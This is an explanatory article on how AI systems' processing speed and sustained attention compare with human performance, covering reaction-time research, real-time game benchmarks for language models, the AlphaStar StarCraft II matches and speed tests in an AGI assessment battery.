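# AI processing speed and sustained attention compared with human performance

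## How speed and attention are measured in people and machines

Processing speed is how quickly a person or a system takes in information, works on it and responds. Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on a task over time. Psychologists have timed human responses since the nineteenth century and have studied lapses of attention since the 1940s. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. Since they came into wide use, people have often said that artificial intelligence (AI) thinks faster than humans and never tires or gets distracted. The claim matters for AI safety because a system that works faster than people can follow would be hard to supervise. It is hard to test because "fast" has several meanings and human performance depends a great deal on who is tested and how.

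### Latency, throughput and completion time

Speed can be measured as latency, completion time or throughput, and a trip to a city 50 miles away shows how they differ. A taxi comes two minutes after the call and drives for an hour with up to four passengers. A train leaves in 25 minutes, takes half an hour and carries 400. Latency is the time from a request to the start of the response, which is two minutes for the taxi and 25 for the train. Completion time is the clock time from receiving a task to finishing it, including waits and failed steps. The train takes 55 minutes and the taxi 62. Throughput is the amount handled per unit of time, and the train's is far higher. If the train breaks down halfway, its completion time grows by the wait for the next one, but its top speed doesn't change.

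How AI systems compare with people also depends on the task. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI models on 50 tasks in which the situation keeps changing while the player thinks. Thirty were on web pages, such as a live auction, and 20 were games, such as steering a snake. They also gave the tasks to 27 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the AI systems every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72.0% of attempts and the best AI system in 31.7%. On the web tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, succeeded in 52.2% of attempts and people in 7.3%.

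Tang and colleagues think that the models took in long instructions quickly, while people needed time to understand unfamiliar rules. The results fit that explanation, but the comparison does not separate it from other possible ones. The human success rate, which comes to 11 in 150 attempts with five people per task, is also oddly low for tasks that the designers had adjusted to be feasible for people. People who bid in online auctions every week might well do better.

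### Speed against accuracy

A speed figure means little without an accuracy figure, because anyone can finish a multiple-choice exam in a minute by guessing. A person or system can usually gain speed by accepting more errors, or gain accuracy by slowing down, which is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration for choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that accuracy varied systematically with the time they took. Bumblebees and house-hunting ants show the trade-off too.

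The usual explanation is that a decision-maker collects noisy evidence and answers when the total reaches a threshold. With a low threshold, the answer comes early, before the noise has averaged out, and is more often wrong. In the simplest form of the drift-diffusion model, the best-known model of this kind, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−av)) and the mean decision time is (a/2v) × tanh(av/2). Here v is the rate at which evidence comes in, a is the distance between the thresholds for the two possible answers, and the noise has a fixed size of 1. Suppose a person's ability, v, stays at 2 while their caution, a, varies. With a at 1, they are right 88% of the time and take an average of 0.19 seconds to decide. Raising a to 2 increases accuracy to 98% and the time to 0.48 seconds, and raising it to 3 increases them to 99.8% and 0.75 seconds.

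This is why Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, warn that neither speed nor accuracy directly measures ability. The common fix of dividing one by the other does not help much, because the relation between them is curved. In the example, the first extra 0.29 seconds raises accuracy by ten percentage points, and the next 0.26 seconds raises it by less than two.

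A better remedy is to measure the same people at several speeds. Heitz describes an experiment he ran with Engle, in which people had to name the middle letter of a row, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds, while the surrounding letters biased them towards the wrong answer. People with high and low working memory were equally inaccurate when badly rushed and about equally accurate with enough time. The groups differed in how steeply accuracy rose in between, which one average per group would have missed.

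Many language models can write reasoning tokens, text in which they work through a problem before answering. Users can choose how much of this text they want, and this setting works roughly like the threshold. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), a test on eye-chart symbols, Grok got 64.1% right in 8 seconds in its fast mode and 96.6% right in 85 seconds in its thinking mode. GPT was slower but less accurate in its thinking mode, scoring 93.3% in 104 seconds, compared with 97.0% in 70 seconds in its fast mode. The times are rough because the experimenters used stopwatches and the times include their own handling, but this can hardly explain Grok's eleven-fold gap.

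Extra reasoning helps a model less when its environment keeps changing while it reasons. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small video games that they could run at natural speed, slow down or freeze between the model's actions. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at natural speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower and 75% when they froze. Raising its reasoning effort from low to very high increased its score from 58% to 66% on versions of the games without time pressure, but only from 8% to 9% at natural speed.

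Removing the reasoning doesn't always help either. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests how well models keep a decision up to date as new text arrives. Without reasoning, two models, Luna and Terra, were about a second faster. Terra stayed fairly accurate (81.9% without time pressure) and its timed score rose, but Luna lost 46.4 points of accuracy and its timed score fell.

### One token after another

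Reasoning takes time because a language model writes one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. To produce one, the model runs a calculation over its context, which is all the text it can currently take into account, and gets a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the context, and the model repeats the calculation. A model can read a long document quickly because all the words are already there and can be processed in parallel. When it writes, it can't calculate the next token until the previous one has been chosen.

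In *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), a pilot study on medical conversations found that two models did best with about 400 tokens of reasoning per turn, which took about four seconds. Response time is roughly the number of tokens times the time per token, so a model that is slower per token can still finish first if it generates fewer tokens. In tests on small computing devices in *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) reached an answer in 21 seconds, and one with 8 billion took 87 seconds for comparable accuracy. The larger model used about 113 tokens of reasoning, while the smaller one, with no limit on its reasoning, averaged 811.

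Part of the delay comes from the servers and the network rather than the model's reasoning. Tang and colleagues tried to remove that part with a "token clock", under which the game advances n/64 seconds if a model writes n tokens before it acts, regardless of hardware speed. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of tasks when the game paused for it, 30.0% on the token clock and 14.0% in real time. Slow serving therefore seems to explain some of the drop from 70.0% to 14.0%, and the length of the reasoning more of it, although the split depends on the choice of 64 tokens per second.

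Running many copies of a model at once raises throughput. Given enough hardware, a thousand copies can answer a thousand unrelated questions in about the time one copy needs for one. Extra copies don't speed up steps that depend on each other, such as the lines of a proof in which each line rests on the one before. If a job contains S hours of work that must be done in order and P hours that can be divided up, N copies need at least S + P/N hours. A ten-hour job with four hours of dependent steps would therefore take at least 4 hours 36 minutes with ten copies and about 4 hours 4 minutes with a hundred, and no number of copies could finish it in less than four hours. Copies can also shorten a search, because the job ends as soon as one of them succeeds.

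### What "attention" means

Psychologists define attention as focusing limited mental resources on some things at the expense of others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human abilities, distinguishes several kinds. Selective attention is focusing on information relevant to the goal and ignoring the rest, as when following a conversation in a noisy room. Sustained attention is keeping that focus over time. Burnell and colleagues point out that more focus is not always better, since a person who shuts out everything except the task will also miss a fire alarm.

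People become worse at detection or less accurate the longer they spend on a monotonous task. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, has been a standard topic since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. Hod (2026), in *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks*, gives resource theory as the leading explanation. According to this theory, even simple monotonous tasks demand continuous focus, which gradually wears down the resources that attention draws on.

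Hod's own contribution is mathematical, with no new experiment. He imagines a worker who must complete a number of operations in a row and goes back to the start after every slip. A small decline in accuracy then greatly reduces the chance of finishing without a slip. A worker who gets each operation right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred in a row, and at 98% the chance is 13%.

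The word "attention" also names a part of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each token, the model scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In the standard version, every earlier token gets some weight, however small, so none is ignored completely. Having this mechanism does not show that a model can pick out what matters and disregard the rest. Testing that requires adding distractions and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

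A model's parameters normally stay the same throughout a long task, so it cannot tire as a person does. However, its context fills up with earlier work, and only an experiment can show whether this reduces its accuracy.

### How fast people react

The simplest test of human speed measures simple reaction time, which is how long a person takes to press a button after something appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in New Zealand and found a mean of 231 milliseconds. The screen and mouse accounted for about 18 milliseconds of that, leaving 213 for the person. Means in other large studies range from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. Equipment may account for some of the spread, since screens, mice and software can add as much as 100 milliseconds.

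Choice reaction time also includes the time taken to decide which button to press. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), by Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 1,466 adults pressed one button for a blue P and another for a letter of a different colour or shape. They took 550 milliseconds on average, and means in other large studies range from 475 to 801. Slower people tended to be more accurate, another example of the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

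Aggarwal and Welleck note that AI agents are slower by comparison, often needing more than ten seconds to choose one action. But when they let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it wrote scripts that found moving keys on the screen and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, about as fast as a person can press a button when there is no choice to make. Its score on the live games rose from 9% to 31%. The gain came from the harness, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions, while the model was no faster. A report of an AI's latency should therefore describe the harness it used.

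### What a human baseline should report

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues want the people and the machine to have the same instructions, answer format and tools. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the reference group. That sample suits questions about people in general, but a study of whether AI could replace lawyers would need a baseline measured on lawyers.

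*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI systems know about chemistry and biology, lists what developers should report about human tests used for comparison: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they ran no human test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the three.

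*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) provides an example of a well-documented human baseline. The researchers recruited 162 US adults for the main study, of whom 112 finished and 104 remained in the analysis. Each person had 120 seconds and up to four tries per puzzle, and earned $12 plus ten cents per correct answer. The pay is relevant because Heitz describes experiments in which rewards and penalties alone moved people towards speed or accuracy. Participants have a reason to hurry when the fee is flat and to slow down when correct answers earn a bonus.

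The tools participants can use matter just as much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants earned £15 an hour and could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. That baseline therefore measures people with AI help rather than unaided human performance.

Human scores also depend on whose results are counted. The human reference for GameWorld, one of the game benchmarks that *VISTA* (2026) draws on, comes from two graduate students in computer science. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) had 517 participants, but its "human" score is the 80th percentile of the attempts at each problem. The researchers chose it because many of the low scores seemed to reflect a lack of effort. That choice is defensible, but it puts the "human" score well above the typical participant's.

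Failed attempts are easy to overlook when measuring human speed, and leaving them out can make people look either faster or slower. *Think Fast* (2026) bases its estimates of how long a problem takes a person on only the 495 successes among 733 human attempts. If each attempt took ten minutes and people kept trying with the same 67.5% chance of success, the average time to a correct answer would be nearly 15 minutes. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that 486 members of the public tried, the median time was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for failed ones. The median for all attempts was 7.4 minutes, so counting only successes makes people look slower.

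Some comparisons use experts' estimates of how long the work would take instead of timing people. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from consulting, banking and law, experts who had not written the tasks carried out 96 of them from scratch. The estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the measured times averaged 1.37 hours, so the estimates were about 24% too high and would overstate an AI system's speed relative to people by the same proportion. The paper gives a figure of 33% because it compares the measured time for the sample with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours.

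## StarCraft II matches and the problem of equal reaction speed

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They don't take turns, so a player who thinks for ten seconds gives the opponent ten seconds to act. Professionals give several commands a second with mouse and keyboard. A program connected directly to the game can give far more, so Google's AI company DeepMind tried to limit its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, to human speed. DeepMind also released recordings of the games, which let outsiders check whether it had succeeded.

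AlphaStar is a neural network that learned by imitating recorded human games and then by playing against versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games took place on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the game's three races. MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO normally plays Zerg.

### Counting actions

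StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), which announced the matches, reports that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

But many human actions achieve nothing. Players repeat an order they have just given, or flick between groups of units to keep their fingers warm. Effective actions per minute (EPM) is meant to exclude such actions. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that TLO's figure was high because of his rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

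*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, looked at what the players were doing when they were fastest. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa's peak came early, while he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably won it the game, when it was picking out weak targets, moving units out of danger and using special abilities. When Korzekwa added pointless clicks to his own play, his average rose from 50 to 130 APM and he did about as well as before.

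Counting only effective actions doesn't solve the problem. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, a top professional, made about 100 actions. Serral made a third of them by holding down a key that turned one larva after another into a soldier. Each action made this way had an effect, but together they took one decision and no aiming.

### What the first limits allowed

AlphaStar had four speed limits in these matches: 600 actions per minute (APM) over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over 60. The software ignored any actions beyond them. DeepMind had taken the values from human statistics, but they are less strict than they look. They allow 50 actions in 5 seconds (600 × 5/60), 100 in 15, 160 in 30 and 300 in 60. AlphaStar could therefore have made 50 actions in five seconds, paused for five and repeated this throughout the game without exceeding any limit.

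People can make 50 actions in five seconds too, but not 50 different and accurately aimed ones. In 15 recorded games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. He found no clear case above about 450 in combat after excluding pointless clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions. Its peak was nearly 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, while one professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215. These figures are approximate, because Korzekwa judged by eye what counted as combat and his software sometimes misplaced actions by a few seconds, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain.

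Other critics reported much higher bursts of more than 1,000 APM for five seconds and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. These figures do not necessarily show a breach of DeepMind's limits, which applied to the commands AlphaStar issued, because the game's own counter can count a single command several times. AlphaStar's speed can only be meaningfully compared with a human player's if both are measured with the same counter.

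AlphaStar also had perfect aim. It gave commands by specifying a unit and a position, so it could never click on the wrong unit, whereas people misclick more often when they hurry. Some players suggested adding random error to clicks made in quick succession, so that AlphaStar would become less accurate as it sped up, as people do. DeepMind kept the perfect aim and later lowered the speed limit instead.

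### Seeing the whole map

A human player sees one part of the map in detail and has to move the game's camera to see another. AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the whole map, so it didn't spend actions on looking around and could direct fights in several places at once.

DeepMind argued that this mattered little, because a version that had to move a camera was almost as strong in its internal ratings. But those ratings came from games against other AI players. When MaNa played a camera version in a live exhibition match in January 2019, he won. He kept harassing its base with a flying transport, and the AI kept responding badly. According to a comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, it chased the transport with three aircraft that cannot shoot at flying targets, when a single fighter would have solved the problem.

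The losing version could no longer see the whole map at once, but it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa. The versions that beat TLO had also trained for about a week, and they lost 94% of their training games against the ones that later beat MaNa. MaNa had also had five games to look for weaknesses. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training were the main causes of the loss, but one game isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

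### The slower version

DeepMind then built a version with tighter limits, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019). It could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, less than half the earlier limit of 50. It also had to use a camera, and moving the camera counted toward the limit. According to a footnote in DeepMind's October announcement of this version, *AlphaStar* (2019), the game's counter can record one such action as up to three, so a burst of 22 could show up as 792 APM.

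The new version took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it observed. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. If those gaps were all equal, an unexpected event would come an average of 185 milliseconds before the next look, which gives a reaction time of about 295 milliseconds. Unequal gaps make the average longer, because an event is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The new version was therefore slower than a person pressing a button at a signal (about 231 milliseconds) and probably faster than a person choosing between two buttons (about 550 milliseconds).

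Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar's peak speeds were well below those of humans. Its Zerg player peaked at 823 effective actions per minute, as counted by the game, while human Zerg players peaked at 4,166. But 4,166 a minute is 69 a second, which nobody can reach by pressing keys one at a time, so the human figure probably comes from held-down keys. The averages were close, at 211 for AlphaStar and 205 for humans. The stronger evidence of fairness is the cap on AlphaStar's action rate, along with games Korzekwa examined that players believed they had played against this version. In those games he saw peaks of at most 380 actions per minute, which occurred outside combat.

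AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's European server, against people who had agreed that they might face it. The final version won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits and is a co-author of the paper, thought AlphaStar's control was excellent but not superhuman. MaNa, who is not an author, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

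### Did speed or strategy win?

Speed alone can't explain AlphaStar's success. Earlier StarCraft programs had taken tens of thousands of actions a minute or seen the entire map at once, but Vinyals and colleagues report that none had beaten even a strong amateur. AlphaStar also remained better than nearly all players after DeepMind more than halved its maximum speed.

Beating nearly all players is easier than beating the best professionals, though. Vinyals and colleagues tested their rating method on TLO's last 200 games, which gave him 6,334 points. AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 with the Protoss, 6,048 with the Terran and 5,835 with the Zerg. In the game's rating system, the chance of winning is roughly Φ(d/568), where d is the difference in points and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Against a player with TLO's rating, AlphaStar would therefore have had a 46% chance of winning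 with the Protoss, 31% with the Terran and 19% with the Zerg. The faster version had won all five of its games against TLO.

This comparison supports the view that speed decided the first matches, but other things had changed too. TLO was not playing his usual race in December, so his rating overstates his strength in those matches. The new version of AlphaStar also had to handle all three races and four maps.

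Vinyals and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which they trained versions of AlphaStar under different speed limits and rated them against a fixed set of AI opponents. The version with the normal limit was rated at 1,540 points. Halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 points, but the rating fell by 121 points at a quarter of the limit and by 395 at a tenth. Surprisingly, raising the limit also lowered the rating, by 129 points when it was doubled and by 148 when it was removed. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions spent their training perfecting unit control and learned less varied strategies.

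This seems to show that AlphaStar didn't need every action it had, at least against other programs. It is weaker evidence about the matches with MaNa, because other programs have perfect aim too, so precise bursts give no special advantage over them. For versions trained only on human games, using the camera lowered the win rate against the game's strongest built-in opponent from 96% to 87%.

Most plausibly, AlphaStar's strategy was good enough to beat almost anyone, and bursts of precise actions turned close contests with professionals into 5–0 wins. Korzekwa also thinks speed probably won those matches, though he is less sure than many of DeepMind's critics. A rematch between the same versions of AlphaStar and the same two players, with AlphaStar limited to 22 actions per five seconds instead of 50, would have been a much better test.

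Two other game-playing programs had a built-in reaction delay. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five. OpenAI raised its reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds in 2018 and noticed no change in how it played. It later beat a professional team, although, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, it played under simplified rules and didn't have to use a camera. Sony's researchers retrained their racing program, Gran Turismo Sophy, with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and its lap times were still faster than the human ones. A racetrack is predictable, so a driver who has practised with a delay can probably learn to steer early. The delays made reaction speeds more equal but didn't reduce differences in precision or in what the program could see.

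### Language models in real-time games

AlphaStar could respond within a fraction of a second because it was a fairly small network trained for one game. Researchers have since turned to language models, which can attempt a game they were never trained to play but may write thousands of tokens before each move. DeepMind had to limit AlphaStar's speed to make its matches fair, but researchers testing language models often pause the game to give the model enough time to choose a move.

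*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models both in real time and with the game paused while they were thinking. The models received screen images from ten games, most of them well known and from the 1990s, and were asked to play to the end. In real time, the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% on average. With pauses, on a set of three games, the best score was 1.6%.

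The apparent threefold improvement comes from averaging over three games instead of ten. Both models completed 4.8% of *Kirby's Dream Land* and 0% of every other game, whether or not the game paused. Averaged over ten games, 4.8% becomes 0.48%, and over three it becomes 1.6%. Only GPT-4o gained from the pause on this measure, going from 0% to 4.8% on *Kirby's Dream Land*. When Zhang and colleagues scored progress in finer steps, every model played better with the pause. Still, slow responses were clearly not the main obstacle for these models, which misread the screen, forgot their goals and fired at enemies that were already dead.

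The effect of time is easier to see in simpler games. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three, which involved crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The game advanced one step each time the model had written a certain number of tokens. If the model hadn't chosen a move by then, the snake kept going straight and the cook stood still.

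A model that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 when it had 4,000. It was often still reasoning about a position that no longer existed, and one of its plans drove the snake into a wall. A model that gave short answers was unaffected by the time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, because it went for the nearest food and trapped itself.

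Wen and colleagues then ran two models side by side. One planned without interruption, while the other looked at the current position near the end of each step, read the plan so far and chose a move. The pair scored 0.90 at the lowest time pressure and 0.58 at the highest. Even the highest pressure was mild by human standards. It allowed 4,000 tokens per step, which take about a minute at the 64 tokens per second that Tang and colleagues assumed for their token clock, whereas AlphaStar's game advanced every 45 milliseconds.

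In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested limits as low as 50 tokens per step, or about 0.8 seconds at the same rate. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on *Snake* and on *Frogger*, another road-crossing game. Cutting the limit from 400 tokens per step to 50 reduced the model's reward by at least 97% if the game had paused for its responses during training, but by 18% if the model had trained in real time with their full method.

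The method has three parts, which Schneider and colleagues added one at a time on *Snake*. At 50 tokens per step, the model scored 0.02 when trained on a game that paused while it reasoned. Training it on a game that kept moving raised the score to 0.55, and showing it new positions while it was still reasoning raised it to 0.60. Starting with slow games and gradually speeding them up raised it to 0.85. The model also did better than a version trained to act without reasoning, so its improvement did not come just from learning to stop reasoning. Much of the weakness of language models under time pressure may therefore come from training in which nothing changes while they reason.

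In these tests, the two-model design earned an average of only 18% of the reward on tasks it had not trained for. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, who used much larger models and allowed at least ten times as many tokens per step.

The strongest models of 2026 still have the problem. GPT-6 Astra failed most of Aggarwal and Welleck's games at natural speed but passed most of them when the games were paused.

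### Does the skill carry over?

AlphaStar's skill was narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three races. When the game's publisher changed the set of maps shortly before the online test, DeepMind kept to the four maps AlphaStar had trained on. An earlier version trained on a single map played decently on others, but less well.

Vinyals and colleagues claim that their training methods are useful elsewhere, but they don't claim this of the trained player. AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded human games before it began to play against itself, and they acknowledge that this kind of imitation only works where many human demonstrations exist. AlphaStar's success is evidence that similar training could produce a strong player of another game, but it is very little evidence that AlphaStar itself could do anything else.

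Schneider and colleagues tested whether a language model's skill carried over to new tasks within the same game. They held back one task in each game during training. Under time pressure, the model lost 31% of its reward on those tasks, compared with 18% on familiar ones. Some of the skill therefore carried over, but a new task in the same game is a much smaller change than a new game or a job outside games.

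A model can perform very differently on closely related games when the harness changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* with navigation tools and hints made for that game. It didn't reach the first checkpoint of the very similar *Pokémon Crystal* without such help in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Speed can't explain that failure, because *Pokémon* waits for the player to move.

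## Ten speed tests taken from human psychology

Psychologists try to measure mental speed separately from the strategy, aim and eyesight that games also test. They use tasks so easy that people differ mainly in how long they take. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) borrowed ten such tests to find out whether AI systems work as fast as people. The tests are part of a larger battery for judging how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

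### The theory behind the battery

The battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which summarizes about a century of results from factor analysis. This statistical method finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For example, someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on another. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three levels as over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones in the middle, and general intelligence, or g, at the top. Three of the broad abilities concern speed: processing speed, reaction and decision speed, and the speed of physical movement.

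*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using this research. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. One of them, Kevin McGrew, helped build CHC theory, which they call the best-validated model of human intelligence, though they also refer readers to its critics.

They chose ten broad abilities that a digital system could have and made each worth 10% of the total score. These are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The speed score comes from ten tests, each worth 1% of the total.

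| Test | Example of a task | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual search | Find the pairs in a list that add up to 10 | Both fail |
| Perceptual comparison | Spot the names that differ between two lists | Both fail |
| Reading speed | Read a passage and answer a question about it | Both pass |
| Writing speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | Both pass |
| Number facility | Multiply 9 by 10 by 11 | Both pass |
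| Simple reaction time | Type "g" whenever a video flashes blue | Both fail |
| Choice reaction time | Name the colour of an image | Both fail |
| Inspection time | Find the one letter that differs between two strings | Both fail |
| Comparison speed | Choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | Both fail |
| Pointer fluency | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds | Both fail |

### The pass rule

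A system earns the 1% for a test if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and otherwise earns nothing. Time spent on needless reasoning counts against it. The tasks in the table are examples, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of task instead of supplying a fixed exam. This lets anyone grade a system, though the researchers accept that graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how long people or the models took on the ten tests, so readers can't tell how much too slow a failing model was.

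The rule also gives no extra credit for a larger advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring reading speed by timing how long a model takes to begin its answer after receiving 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. Most people need several hours to read that much. A model that starts answering within ten seconds gets the same 1% as one that takes a few hours.

Such a timing doesn't show that the model understood the text, which the test's definition also requires. The example comprehension question is what "feelies" are. The word comes from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, so a model that had learned about the novel in training could answer without reading the passage.

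### Why both models scored three out of ten

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the seven failures mainly to the models' weakness with images, sound and computer controls. In their assessment, GPT-4 (2023) couldn't handle these at all, and GPT-5 (2025) handled them slowly. GPT-5 also often took a long time when it reasoned before answering. Khoja and Hiscott add in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that it sometimes seemed to reason at length about tasks too simple to need it. Khoja also co-authored the battery.

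This explains some of the failures better than others. All four comparison-speed examples are plain text, which GPT-4 could read, so its lack of vision can't explain why it failed that test. It may have answered incorrectly, or correctly but too late. People make simple choices like these in about a second or less, so even a short network or server delay could decide the result. Multiplying three numbers takes a person longer, which gives a model more time to make up for a slow start.

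GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) have the same speed score, even though GPT-5 had gained the ability to see and hear, because the scoring rule gives zero both when a model lacks an ability and when it has the ability but is slow.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores on the project's website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now old. *RAIL* (2026) tests newer models on audio and includes versions of the reaction-time and inspection-time tests, but it asks the models to choose answers such as "same" or "different". This tests whether a model can tell two sounds apart but doesn't measure how fast it does so.

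Newer models would probably still fail some of the reaction tests, since those Tang and colleagues tested in 2026 took much longer than people to act in games. GPT-6 Astra might pass the simple reaction and pointer tests if it could write code first, as it did in Aggarwal and Welleck's games. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to keep making models faster.

### Should speed count as an ability?

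Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework (Burnell and colleagues) also divides intelligence into ten parts: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The list does not include speed.

They accept that speed is partly cognitive, because how fast a system solves a problem depends on its strategy and on how well it connects the problem to what it knows. But speed also depends on hardware and the network, so they decided that it does not fit well as a separate ability. Instead, they want testers to measure it alongside every other ability. A self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time as well as correctly, and a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes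 six hours.

Hendrycks and colleagues include speed because they want to test AI on all the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. But they leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". By that reasoning, servers and network connections shouldn't count either. If OpenAI moved GPT-5 to chips that ran twice as fast, the model could pass more of the tests while giving the same answers. A token clock like the one Tang and colleagues used would remove this effect, at least for text.

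Still, people who use or supervise an AI system have to deal with the speed it actually runs at, which depends partly on its hardware. Timing the whole system is the right measurement for them, though it doesn't measure how well the model thinks.

Burnell and colleagues also propose a more informative scale, the percentage of people that a system outperforms. A system that reacts slightly more slowly than average might outperform 45% of people, but Hendrycks and colleagues would give it zero. So far, the profiles in the DeepMind framework are of hypothetical systems, so they can't show how GPT-5 or any other real system would do.

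### What speed reveals about people

Speed tests became part of intelligence research because faster people tend to do better on other mental tests. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The correlation between reaction time and general intelligence (g) was about −0.22 when people responded to a single signal and about −0.40 when they chose between eight. The correlations are negative because higher intelligence goes with shorter times. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in intelligence that reaction time accounts for, about 5% and 16%. A reaction-time test is therefore a weak guide to any one person's intelligence.

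One explanation compares people to computers. As *Binet's Error* describes it, everyone is supposed to use essentially the same mental procedure for such easy tasks, but some people have faster processors, which would help with every other mental task too. Mashburn (2023) describes a rival explanation based on executive attention, the ability to avoid distraction and stay focused. On this view, slow responses could partly reflect lapses of attention. DeepMind's framework would test attention separately, while the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues has no separate score for it.

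Some of the correlation may also come from time limits on the intelligence tests. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* notes that many studies use timed tests. On such tests, a fast person gets through more questions before time runs out.

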